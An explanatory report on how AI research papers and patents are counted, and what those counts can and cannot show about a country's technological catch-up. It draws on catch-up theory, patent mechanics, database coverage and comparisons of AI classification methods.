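# AI Research and National Technological Catch-Up: What Paper and Patent Data Can Show

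## What is technological catch-up, and what do papers and patents record of it?

Technological catch-up is the narrowing of the gap in technology or productivity between a country and the leading countries. Productivity means output per hour of work or, in a broader measure, output relative to all the labour and capital used. The frontier, as economists use the term, is the most advanced technology or the highest productivity that any country has reached at a given time. South Korea is the usual modern example of catch-up. Its income per head rose from about 10% of the American level in 1960 to 70% by the end of the 2010s (Lee 2024, *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea*).

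Catch-up concerns one country's distance from a leader, while convergence concerns the spread of incomes across the whole world. Fagerberg and Godinho (2003), in *Innovation and catching-up*, distinguish the two because some countries can catch up while others fall further behind. They cite the historian David Landes's estimate that the ratio of income per head in the richest country to that in the poorest was about 5 to 1 250 years ago and is about 400 to 1 today.

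Catch-up has two meanings when applied to artificial intelligence (AI). Catch-up in AI happens when a country's AI research output or capability approaches that of the leaders. China's government set this goal in a 2017 national plan. It admitted a gap with developed countries in basic research, algorithms, semiconductors and skilled labour, and set 2030 as the date for competing for global leadership. *Artificial Intelligence in the development strategy of contemporary China* measures China's progress against the United States by scientific publications, patents and investment. Catch-up through AI research happens when a country's AI research brings its economy-wide productivity closer to that of the leaders.

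AI research can grow without technological catch-up, and catch-up can happen without AI research. A country's universities could triple their share of the world's AI papers while its farms, shops and offices went on working as before. Another country could publish almost nothing on AI and still catch up by buying AI systems from abroad and using them to raise its productivity.

### Why followers might catch up, and why many have not

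The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic reason to expect catch-up in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that a country that starts late may develop differently, and faster, because it can borrow technology that the leader had to invent. He therefore called Karl Marx's claim that the advanced country shows the backward one its future a half-truth. Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, traces the idea that a latecomer may skip a generation of technology to the same argument.

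Borrowing technology was difficult, though, because nineteenth-century industry needed ever larger plants, and followers lacked the capital, skills and entrepreneurs to build them. They had to find substitutes, such as the large investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, objects that the model doesn't adequately account for the many countries that failed to develop, or for who controls the state that is supposed to intervene. Gerschenkron himself allowed for exceptions to the industrial route, such as Denmark, which caught up by selling farm products to a fast-growing British market without entering the advanced industries of the day.

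Catch-up depends heavily on how hard it is to borrow technology. Fagerberg and Godinho contrast Gerschenkron with Thorstein Veblen, who argued in 1915 that machine technology, unlike the older skills that craftsmen carried in their heads, could pass between countries in definite form and without much trouble. AI partly fits both views. Anyone can read a published paper or download an open model, as Veblen would have expected, but using them at scale takes computing power, data and engineers, and poorer countries have less of all three.

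The American economist Moses Abramovitz explained the mechanism of catch-up and then tested it. If a leader and a follower each replace a twenty-year-old machine, the leader gains twenty years of progress, because its old machine was the best available when bought. The follower gains forty, because its old machine was already twenty years out of date when bought. The further behind a country is, the more it gains from each replacement, so its gains shrink as it catches up. *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) adds a condition called social capability, meaning the education and the political, commercial and financial institutions that let a country exploit technology already in use elsewhere. A country's potential for fast growth is strong when it is technologically backward but socially advanced. Abramovitz conceded that no one knew quite what social capability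 meant or how to measure it, which makes this part of the theory hard to refute.

Abramovitz's evidence came from Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. He ranked the countries by starting productivity and by later growth, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that the order had exactly reversed, with the least productive country growing fastest. He found −0.97 over the whole period. The pattern was much less consistent over shorter periods, with correlations of −0.32 for 1870–1890, +0.48 for 1938–1950, when war had devastated several of the lagging countries, and −0.13 for 1973–1979. The long-run figure also overstates the support for the theory, because all 16 countries were rich by the time Maddison compiled the data. A country that began poor and stayed poor could not be in the sample.

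Even if borrowing technology is cheaper than inventing it, a follower has a reason to pay for its own research, because doing research helps it use what others discover. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge produced elsewhere, and Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that it depends largely on what the learner already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned the programming language LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first language. Firms that do their own research likewise make better use of other people's. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already built a model of research spending in which research both produces new knowledge and helps a firm use knowledge from outside. Two further points matter for a country with a small research base.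 A few well-informed specialists are not enough if nobody around them can follow what they report. And a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to enter it later, because it no longer knows enough to judge what is worth learning.

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, and their argument is less certain to hold for nations. A firm's laboratory and factory are under the same management, but a country's AI researchers may have no dealings with its manufacturers. Absorptive capacity also comes from production experience and from sending staff away for advanced training. The argument therefore gives a follower country a reason to do research, but it doesn't show that research is the best use of the money.

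Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, bring these ideas together in one model. In the long run every country in it grows at the same rate as the frontier, and a country's absorptive capacity and institutions determine how far behind it stays. A simpler equation, in the style of a model that Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published in 1966, shows why. Let A be the follower's level of technology, F the frontier's, and φ the speed at which the follower takes in what it lacks:

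growth rate of A = φ × (F − A) / A

If the frontier grows by 2% a year and φ is 0.02, the follower settles at half the frontier's level, because that is the only level at which it also grows by 2%. If φ then rises to 0.06, the follower's growth jumps to 6%, slows as the gap narrows, and returns to 2% when it reaches three quarters of the frontier's level. So if AI research helps a country mainly by raising φ, the gain will look like a temporary rise in growth, and anyone looking for permanently faster growth will miss it.

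### From research to productivity

Several steps lie between an AI laboratory and a more productive economy, and each leaves a different kind of record.

| Step | Written trace | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Papers, preprints, public code | Work that companies keep secret; most failures |
| Invention | Patent applications | Inventions that the law excludes or the owner hides |
| Product | Sales figures, catalogues, barcodes | Tools that a firm builds for its own use |
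| Adoption | Surveys, counts of users | Informal use by individual workers |
| Productivity | National accounts | Which technology caused the change |

Papers and patents cover only the first two steps, and only in part. Matt Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, reports survey results in which manufacturers patented about half of their new products and less than a third of their new production processes. Many countries generally do not allow patents on mathematical methods or computer programs, although some allow them on software that has a technical character, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A better way of training a neural network (a program that learns from examples) may therefore appear in a paper but not a patent, be patented in one country but not another, or be kept as a trade secret and appear in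 neither papers nor patents.

Papers and patents record almost nothing about adoption. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading X-rays writes no paper and files no patent. Economists who study adoption measure use instead. Acemoglu and colleagues compare income per head with telegrams per head in 1900, telephone lines per head in 1950 and the share of people online in 2000, and each time the richer countries used more. They add that such correlations do not prove that technology caused the wealth.

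Productivity gains may also appear in a different industry or country from the invention. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), the economist Zvi Griliches imagines a new plough invented in a chemical company's laboratory. Researchers would count it under chemicals when studying the returns to research, under farm machinery when studying investment, and under agriculture when studying productivity. Similarly, a patent on a Canadian invention adds to Canada's total even if the farms that gain from it are in Kenya.

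Research also does not have to pass through every step. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a country's AI researchers may contribute by helping local firms choose, adapt and run foreign systems. The country would then have papers and higher productivity, with no domestic patent or product in between. A low patent count is therefore weak evidence that a country's research has not benefited it.

### What a patent is

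A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of application. In return, the inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The invention must be new, have a practical use, and not be obvious to someone skilled in the field.

In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian company applies to Brazil's patent office on 3 March 2020 for a patent on a system that recognises crop disease in drone photographs. According to a 2017 guide by the European Patent Office (EPO), the company may file the same invention elsewhere within twelve months and claim priority from the first application, so that offices abroad treat the invention as if it had reached them on the original date. The company files in the United States and at the EPO in February 2021, and all three applications share the priority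 date of 3 March 2020. Statisticians often prefer the priority date because it is closest to the moment of invention. Offices generally publish applications 18 months after that date, so outsiders first learn of this one in September 2021. Any count of very recent patents is therefore incomplete.

Examiners then decide whether to grant each application. Suppose the American office grants the patent, the EPO refuses it and Brazil's office has yet to rule. The company now has three applications and one patent, which applies only in the United States. A Kenyan firm may build the same system for Kenyan farmers without paying anyone. No patent covers the whole world. Under a WIPO scheme, one international application has the effect of separate national ones, but each national or regional office still makes its own decision, and some are stricter than others. Griliches gives grant rates of over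 90% in France until the mid-1970s, about 80% in Britain and 35% in Germany, so a granted patent did not mean the same thing in all three countries.

If a company files for one invention in three countries, counting every application would credit it with three inventions. Patent families prevent this by grouping applications filed in different countries for the same invention, which are linked by their priority claims. The EPO's *DOCDB simple patent family* contains applications with identical technical content and exactly the same priorities. Its *INPADOC extended patent family* is looser and includes any application that shares at least one priority with another member, so two members may share no priority and be linked only through a third. The OECD paper *Insight into different types of patent families* found that extended families and several rival definitions gave identical results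 for about 75% of families whose earliest priority fell in the 1990s, and that results for the rest depended on the definition.

Examiners also give each application classification codes, which describe the technology. Most offices use the International Patent Classification (IPC), which WIPO administers. The EPO and the American office jointly run a finer version, the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC). Codes in both systems run from broad to narrow. In the code G06N 3/08, G stands for physics, G06 for computing, G06N for computing based on specific models such as neural networks, and 3/08 for the methods by which such networks learn. Patent offices designed these systems to help examiners find earlier inventions, so the groupings are not always what an economist would expect. Griliches mentions an American subclass that held both a water pistol and a dispenser for holy water. Codes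 can also give a false picture of a country's technology. An early American scheme for translating patent classes into industries put engine patents under both cars and aircraft. As a result, Japan's car engine patents made it appear to be advancing rapidly in aviation when its aircraft industry was still rudimentary.

A patent cites earlier patents and sometimes scientific articles. The citations it later receives, called forward citations, are a rough sign of its importance. A field's technology cycle time is the average age of the patents that each of its patents cites, averaged over the field. It measures how quickly knowledge in the field goes out of date.

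### What the databases hold

A bibliographic database holds a record of each paper, though not necessarily the paper itself. The record lists the title, abstract, authors, their institutions, journal or conference, date, subject labels and references. Analysts can use the institutions' addresses to credit a paper to a country. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by the company Clarivate, charge for access and index selected journals and conferences. OpenAlex, a free database from the non-profit organisation OurResearch, covers far more, including preprints (papers that authors post before any journal has reviewed them) and many journals outside the English-speaking world. This wider coverage also brings in more duplicates and more records with missing addresses. A country whose researchers publish mainly in local journals will look more productive in OpenAlex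 than in the other two.

The main statistical source for patents is PATSTAT, a database that the European Patent Office (EPO) compiles from the records of patent offices around the world. It lists applications, applicants, inventors, dates, classification codes, citations and patent families.

None of these databases definitively identifies which items concern AI, so an AI paper or patent is one that some stated method classifies as such. Precision and recall measure how well a method does this. Precision is the share of the items it labels as AI that really are AI, and recall is the share of all the real AI items that it finds. Suppose a database contains 100 real AI papers, and a search returns 120 papers, of which 80 are AI. Precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%, because 40 of the results are not AI papers. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, because the search missed 20 AI papers.

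The total is wrong by 20, which may matter little to someone who only wants to know whether AI research is growing. Comparisons between countries are more easily distorted. Suppose the 100 real papers came equally from two countries, and the search found 45 from the first and 35 from the second, perhaps because the second country's authors more often write in a language the search terms do not cover. Even after someone removes the 40 irrelevant papers, the first country appears to lead by 56% to 44%, although each produced 50 papers.

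## How does a database decide that a paper is about AI?

Any method of finding AI papers has to define what counts as AI, and specialists disagree about this. De Kleijn, Siebert and Huggett write in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the publisher Elsevier, that the term has no universally agreed definition and that different parts of society use very different words for it. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) report in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* that Elsevier asked outside experts to comment on its search terms, and that the experts could not agree on a set that covered the field without including much outside it.

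AI methods also spread well beyond computer science. A doctor who trains a neural network to read X-rays publishes in a medical journal, and an economist who uses one to predict loan defaults publishes in a finance journal. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tracked this spread across 333 fields of research by searching 137 million publications for 214 AI phrases.

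The vocabulary of AI also changes over time. In the 1980s the fashionable term was "expert systems", programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists. Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, describe how companies adopted them from 1980 to 1987, then lost interest because they were costly to maintain and hard to update. Researchers moved on to "intelligent agents" and statistical learning in the 1990s. Analysts still disagree about whether to search for the old term. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) leaves "expert systems" out of its AI search because the phrase would bring in too many irrelevant papers, while other analysts treat it as one of the most reliable signs of AI.

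Suppose researchers at a Kenyan university publish "Detecting cassava mosaic disease on smallholder farms" in an agronomy journal. According to the abstract, they photographed 4,000 leaves and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones. The abstract does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Most people would call this AI research, but whether a database counts it in Kenya's total depends on how the database identifies AI papers.

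### Keyword lists

The simplest method searches titles and abstracts for fixed phrases. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone misses the cassava paper. A longer list of phrases will find it, but someone has to choose them.

Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, set out a repeatable procedure for choosing search terms. They began with Web of Science papers that clearly concerned AI, taking 8,604 computing papers that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and 32,640 papers from 19 specialist journals. From these they drew 214 frequent keywords. Nine of the keywords often appeared alongside "artificial intelligence", and adding that phrase made a core list of ten terms, including "neural network", "machine learning" and "expert system".

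They then gave each remaining keyword a hit ratio:

hit ratio = papers with the keyword that the core list also finds / all papers with the keyword

The researchers scored each keyword by the share of papers containing it that the core list had already found. They accepted any keyword that scored 70% or more and rejected any that scored 30% or less. For each keyword in between, they read 25 abstracts that the core list had missed and generally kept the keyword if more than half concerned AI. "Random forest", a method that combines many decision trees, appeared in 14,190 papers, of which the core list found 6,594, or 46.5%. They kept it because 23 of the 25 abstracts concerned AI, and rejected "adaptive learning" because only 12 did. The abbreviation "AI" scored under 18%, because in scientific papers it also stands for artificial insemination, avian influenza and aridity index. The finished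 search has 99 keywords and also includes every paper from journals that Web of Science classes under artificial intelligence.

The cassava paper passes because "neural network" is on the core list. It would have failed if it had mentioned only "a computer vision system". "Computer vision" had a hit ratio of 28.7%, so Liu and colleagues rejected the term without reading a sample, although computer vision is an established branch of AI. Terms from any research community that seldom uses the core terms will have a low hit ratio, even if the community's work is plainly AI.

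Elsevier's method gives terms different weights. Its analysts began with 800,000 candidate terms from textbooks, syllabi, patents and news, and cut them to about 800. Internal experts then rated each term as a core, medium or low indicator of AI. According to the methodological appendix of the AI Index (2021), an annual statistical report from Stanford University, a core term adds five points to a paper's score, a medium term three and a low term one, and the total is divided by the length of the title and abstract. If "convolutional neural network" were a core term and "image classification" a medium one, an abstract about cassava that contained both would earn eight points, which would count for less if the abstract were long. A program trained on papers that experts had labelled then uses these scores to decide whether the paper is about AI.

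Keyword lists become outdated. Dunham and colleagues, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compiled 100 terms in early 2019 and tested them on papers from 2010 to 2019. The list's F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was 0.61 for 2019 papers and steadily lower for earlier years. Accuracy also falls for papers published after a list is compiled. Liu and colleagues tested "chatbot" in 2020 and rejected it because only 8 of the 25 abstracts concerned AI. Neither their list nor CSET's contains "large language model", so both could miss a 2026 paper about a farm advice service that uses one.

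### Subject taxonomies

A taxonomy is a fixed scheme of subjects. The database assigns papers to subjects, and the analyst decides which subjects count as AI.

OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, takes its papers from OpenAlex, which tags each record with subjects from a set of about 65,000. According to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, OECD.AI counts a paper as AI only if OpenAlex has tagged it with a subject in the "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" fields. Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or natural language processing count only if they also belong to one of those two fields. The OECD calls the results conservative. The cassava paper might be tagged "cassava", "plant pathology" and "computer vision" and still not count.

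Dimensions, a database owned by Digital Science, sorts papers into broader subjects called fields of research. In *Research on artificial intelligence*, Draux counts two core fields, artificial intelligence and machine learning, and four applied ones: computational biology, computational mathematics, computational chemistry and computational psychology. None of the six is agricultural, so the cassava paper is left out unless Dimensions classes it under one of them. But a chemist's simulation of a molecule counts even if it uses no AI. A definition that includes applied work can still leave out the applications that matter most to a poorer country.

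### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Dunham and colleagues took their examples from arXiv, an open archive of preprints where authors tag their own papers by subject and editors review the tags. They counted a paper as AI if it was tagged as artificial intelligence, natural language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. About 107,000 of the 1.06 million papers posted from 2010 to 2019 qualified. Their classifier used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it would have one of those tags.

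On arXiv papers held back from training, the classifier reached 83% precision and 85% recall, compared with 76% and 43% for CSET's keyword list and 74% and 49% for CSET's adaptation of Elsevier's method. These figures measure agreement with the tags on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, so they do not show how well the classifier would work on papers about crops or patients. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) has the same limitation, because it also used arXiv tags as the standard when testing whether chatbots could replace expert labellers.

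Dunham and colleagues saw the problem and applied their classifier only to Web of Science categories likely to overlap with arXiv. Their list included plant sciences but not agronomy, so they would have run the classifier on the cassava paper if it had appeared in a plant science journal, but not if it had appeared in an agronomy journal. They named agriculture and medicine as areas for later work. CSET has since trained new models, and in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024), Aiken, Dunham and colleagues extended the approach to cybersecurity and to chip design and fabrication.

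The AI Index now uses the CSO Classifier, which combines text analysis with the Computer Science Ontology, a taxonomy of 15,000 computing topics and the links between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes three steps. The program first searches the title and abstract for exact topic names. It then uses word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that related words lie close together, to find topics that the text implies without naming. Finally, it removes outliers and adds broader topics above the ones it has found. The first step alone should identify the cassava paper as AI, because its abstract contains "convolutional neural network."

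The paper would probably still be missing from the AI Index total, because the report labels that total "AI publications in CS" (computer science). By this measure, the world produced about 258,000 English-language AI papers in 2024, 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex. The figure is often useful for measuring computer science, but it does not include all research that uses AI.

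### How much the total changes

Liu and colleagues ran four published searches on the same set of Web of Science journal articles from 2010 to May 2020. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone found 13,310 articles. A second search, which took its keywords from 23 core AI papers and expert advice, found 57,993 but missed more than two thirds of the articles the first had found. Liu and colleagues' own search found 337,174, and one designed for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) found 532,314, 40 times as many as the first.

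Much of the gap at the top came from papers that used statistical methods. WIPO's search included "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic", which together returned 195,477 articles, only about 2% of which Web of Science classed under artificial intelligence. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient recovers, and medical researchers use it constantly. Liu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own search struck the best balance, but their manual check supports them here, since it found that very few of the medical and public health papers concerned AI.

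*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reports a larger comparison of four methods, applied to 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. The keyword search used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. The taxonomy method scored each paper by how closely its text matched descriptions of each subject, and counted it as AI if AI or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. The third method was a newer classifier trained on arXiv papers, with 89% precision and 87% recall on arXiv papers. The last method grouped papers that cite one another into clusters, and counted every paper in a cluster as AI if most of them appeared to be about AI.

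| Method | AI papers found (millions) | Share of papers from 13 top AI conferences found | China's share of AI papers | US share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 | 50% | 44% | 13% |
| Subject taxonomy | 2.72 | 44% | 41% | 13% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 | 81% | 38% | 14% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 | 76% | 35% | 13% |

The taxonomy and the classifier gave almost the same total, but only 56% of the papers that each method found were also found by the other. Of the roughly 5 million papers that at least one method labelled as AI, all four agreed on only 595,000, about 12%. The conference test has a weakness, because the classifier had trained on many of the same papers. Even so, the keyword search missed half the papers from the field's leading conferences, which makes it a poor basis for a national total.

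The cassava paper would pass the keyword search and probably the arXiv-trained classifier, since its abstract resembles those of image-recognition papers on arXiv. The taxonomy method could miss it if its three highest-scoring subjects were all agricultural. If it mostly cited work on cassava disease, the citation-cluster method would probably group it with agronomy papers and exclude the whole cluster.

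The choice of database also affects how many papers are counted as AI research. In *When AI Classifies*, Cheng and Schintler (2026) searched for AI research in public administration, the academic study of how governments work, by applying the same AI terms to two kinds of Web of Science record and three kinds of OpenAlex record. Searching titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in Web of Science found 959 papers. Searching OpenAlex's automatically assigned concepts found 494, and the other three methods found between 133 and 387. All the OpenAlex searches found fewer papers than the largest Web of Science search, even though OpenAlex held about 246,000 English-language public administration records, compared with 153,000 in Web of Science.

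Among papers with a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for each publication, only two appeared in both the set of 959 and the set of 494. This small overlap overstates the effect of the AI definition, because the databases also differed in which papers they assigned to public administration, and only 57% of the 494 had a DOI to match on. The study covers one small field and does not compare countries.

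Its finding about growth may matter more widely. In the OpenAlex concepts, AI research in public administration grew steadily from 1980, with a median publication year around 2011 or 2012. In Web of Science, it rose suddenly from 2023, with a median year of 2024. Depending on the database, an analyst could place the start of the field about four decades earlier or later.

Estimates of worldwide growth vary as well. The OECD's *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* (2020) found that AI publications had grown by 23% a year since 2015. Liu and colleagues' figures imply growth of about 14% a year between the five-year periods 2010–2014 and 2015–2019. The AI Index total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, which is roughly 9% a year, and grew by 6.3% in 2024. The periods differ, so some of the gap may reflect a real slowdown. But the estimates would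 probably differ even over the same years, because the AI Index counts only AI papers within computer science and so misses the spread of AI into other fields.

Ageing keyword lists also distort measured growth. If the actual number of AI papers doubles between 2010 and 2019, and a list written in 2019 finds 60% of the papers from that year but only 40% of those from 2010, the count will triple. In OpenAlex, the number of records drops for 2024, which the OECD attributes mainly to one-off changes in how OpenAlex processes its data. A country whose AI output seems to fall in that year may have published as much as before.

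### Which countries gain and which lose

The definition of AI changes China's share of AI papers much more than America's. In the comparison by Schoeberl and colleagues, China's share ranged from 35% to 44% across four methods, while the US share stayed at 13% or 14% and the European Union's at 14% to 16%. Language probably explains much of this. Chinese-language papers made up 26% of the keyword results and 16% of the citation-cluster results, and China's share was lower under methods that found a smaller proportion of Chinese-language papers. The keyword search included Chinese terms, whereas the classifier worked only on English text. China led under every method, with roughly 2.7 to 3.4 papers for each American one.

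Draux's figures seem to contradict this, but they are inconsistent, so they are weak evidence for any effect of the definition. They give the United States 30% of AI papers and China 18% over roughly the past decade, which would mean that a broader set of fields reverses the ranking. The US total of 772,000 papers would require an average of at least 64,000 a year, even if it covered all twelve years from 2012 to 2023. Yet Draux also reports that China led the world in 2023 with nearly 60,000 papers and that the United States came third.

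Comparing separate studies is no safer. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) follows the OECD.AI rule and gives China nearly 36% of AI papers in 2025, while the AI Index gives it 17.8% in 2024. Both use OpenAlex, but they also treat papers shared between countries and missing affiliations differently, so we can't attribute the gap to the definition of AI alone.

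None of these studies shows whether developing economies other than China, such as Kenya, Brazil or India, do better or worse under a narrow definition. Schoeberl and colleagues report separate shares only for China, the United States and the European Union. Liu and colleagues compare the four searches only by total, and Cheng and Schintler do not compare countries. Hung says that a broader definition than the OECD's would include more applied AI work, but does not calculate which countries would benefit.

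There is still good reason to expect a bias against countries whose AI research is mostly applied. Suppose one country publishes 1,000 AI papers a year, 800 of them in applied fields such as agriculture and health, while a richer country publishes 10,000, of which 4,000 are applied. The richer country publishes 10 times as many AI papers, but a method that counts only computer science papers would find 6,000 against 200, or 30 times as many. An analyst could test whether real countries differ in this way by running a narrow and a broad search on the same records and comparing the results for each country.

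Language could add to the bias. The CSET keyword lists contain only English and Chinese terms, so a Brazilian paper about *redes neurais* (neural networks) with an abstract only in Portuguese would match none of them. The taxonomy method also depends on English text. For papers in other languages, Schoeberl and colleagues estimated subjects from the papers they cite or are cited by, which worked for about one in five. Citation clusters found the most papers in languages other than English and Chinese, because they do not depend on the words in the abstract.

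If these biases stay constant, they distort trends less than levels. A method that misses 80% of a country's AI papers every year will greatly undercount the total but get the growth rate right. The bias can change, however, when a country's researchers move from computer science to applying AI in farming and medicine. Under a narrow definition, the country's count could stay flat while its real AI output grew, so it would appear to be falling behind in AI even as its research became more useful to its own economy.

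## How are AI patents told apart from other patents?

Patent examiners give each patent codes that describe its technology, but no single code covers all of AI, so an analyst can't find every AI patent by counting those with one code. The closest is G06N, the subclass that includes neural networks. It suits inventions within AI itself, such as a faster way to train a network. But examiners also classify inventions by their use, so AI for medicine, farming or manufacturing often sits under the codes for those fields. The imaginary Brazilian company's system for recognising crop disease in drone photographs could fall under image recognition, agriculture or both, and might have no G06N code.

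Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official class for AI patents (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Patents in the United States and China*). When researchers at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) extended their AI dataset to 2023, they could not reuse their earlier searches because new classification codes had replaced many of the old ones (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025, *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*). Analysts have therefore devised other methods of identifying AI patents, each based on a different idea of what AI is.

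### Words, citations and codes

A keyword search counts a patent as AI if its text uses the field's usual vocabulary. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) searched the full text of US patents granted from 1990 to 2019 for about 40 terms that the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern compiled in 2018. The terms cover symbolic systems (programs that manipulate symbols by rules), learning algorithms and robotics. The search found 54,145 patents, although the paper's appendix gives 67,187. Four terms were enough to find most of these patents: "machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition".

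The word "robot" is a doubtful sign of AI, because a welding arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements is also a robot. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) separates traditional robots from robots with AI functions in patents from 1980 to 2019. The two followed different paths, and patents on robots with AI functions accelerated sharply from the early 2010s. A search for "robot" counts both kinds, which favours countries that make industrial machinery. For example, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc is among the five largest patent owners in Hötte and colleagues' keyword set, but it isn't in the top ten under any of their other methods.

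A second approach treats AI as a product of academic research. Hötte and colleagues counted a patent as AI if it cited at least one scientific paper that Web of Science classes under artificial intelligence. They found 178,004 patents, including some that use none of the usual AI terms. But the method misses AI patents that cite no papers, and only about 34% of US patents granted in 2019 cited any science. It also favors industries that cite papers often. Pharmaceutical companies account for 17% of the patents in this set and about 1% in the sets found by other methods, probably because drug and biotechnology patents cite papers so often and a single citation to an AI paper is enough for a patent to be counted.

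WIPO's 2019 method identifies AI patents by combining classification codes with keywords for AI techniques such as deep learning, functions such as vision and language, and fields of use such as health. Some codes or phrases are enough on their own to count a patent as AI, while others count only in combination. WIPO's search was the broadest that Liu and colleagues tried on papers, but it is fairly strict on US patents, where it finds 158,652. About 95% of these fall under physics, the section of the classification that includes computing, because the method is mostly limited to that section. It could therefore easily miss an AI invention that examiners classed only under agriculture.

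The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) also combines CPC codes with AI phrases, and takes account of generative AI. Its method for choosing codes and phrases is semi-automated, so analysts can easily update both as the field changes, whereas a fixed list goes out of date. The method still misses AI patents that have neither a recognised code nor a recognised phrase.

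### The US patent office's classifier

The USPTO trained neural networks to recognise AI patents from examples. *Inventing AI* (Toole, Pairolero and colleagues, 2020) used a separate model for each of eight branches of AI: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and AI hardware.

Every model needed examples of patents that were on its topic and patents that were not. For machine learning, the researchers ran a narrow search across several classification systems and kept 959 documents that were very likely to be about machine learning, which they called the seed set. They then set aside all documents related to the seeds through patent families, citations or shared codes, along with all documents linked to those. They drew 15,000 documents at random from the remaining 11.2 million as examples of patents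 that were not about machine learning, or "anti-seeds".

Each model used a document's abstract, claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent protects) and citations to estimate the probability that it belonged to the model's branch. A document counted as AI if at least one of the eight models put that probability at 50% or more. Of 11.7 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to early 2019, 1.26 million, or 10.8%, counted as AI. Only 149,278 of these were classed as machine learning, far fewer than planning and control (769,171) or knowledge processing (705,012), which are broad branches that include a good deal of older software. A document can belong to several branches.

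To test the result, patent examiners read 368 documents from outside the training sets and judged 40 to be AI. The models had labelled 37 as AI, and the examiners agreed on 15 of those. Precision was 40.5% (15 of 37) and recall was 37.5% (15 of 40).

Accuracy, the share of all 368 documents that the models labelled correctly, was 87.2%. Because most patents are not AI, a program that answered "not AI" every time would have scored higher, at 89.1%. The precision and recall figures are uncertain because they rest on so few documents. By a standard calculation of sampling error, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%. Pairolero and colleagues argue that the scores still approximate those for US patents as a whole, since the training sets made up less than 1% of all documents.

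The tool still came close to the right total, labelling 37 documents when the true number was 40. Pairolero and colleagues explain this with an identity, because both sides equal the number of AI documents that the tool correctly finds:

true number of AI documents × recall = number labelled AI × precision

If a method of identifying AI patents has equal precision and recall, its total is right, even if both are low and most of the patents it counts are not AI patents. As with papers, these errors do more harm to comparisons between countries than to an overall count.

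The examiners' own judgements were not always consistent either. Two examiners read each document. They agreed that 31 were AI and 253 were not, but disagreed on the other 84. A fifth examiner decided those cases and classed only nine as AI. Many patents describe a device that receives a signal, processes it by programmed rules and acts on the result, and Pairolero and colleagues say it is hard to decide when such processing counts as AI. Hardware is also hard to classify, because a faster chip may speed up AI and every other kind of computing.

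The tool scored poorly, but the older methods did worse on the same documents. Toole and colleagues recreated WIPO's search, which labelled six documents as AI, four of them correctly, for 67% precision but only 10% recall. Their version of the Cockburn search, which used two American patent classes and keywords in titles, found none of the 40 AI documents. Searches by code and keyword tend to return fewer false results but miss far more AI documents.

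The 2023 update switched the models' word representations to BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text. It also added harder training examples, including 1,147 labels that graduate students gave to documents that were difficult for a model to classify. In a sample of 30 documents that the old and new versions classified differently, the update had 68% precision and 79% recall, compared with 50% and 21% for the original. These scores cover only disputed documents, so they cannot be compared with the earlier 40.5%.

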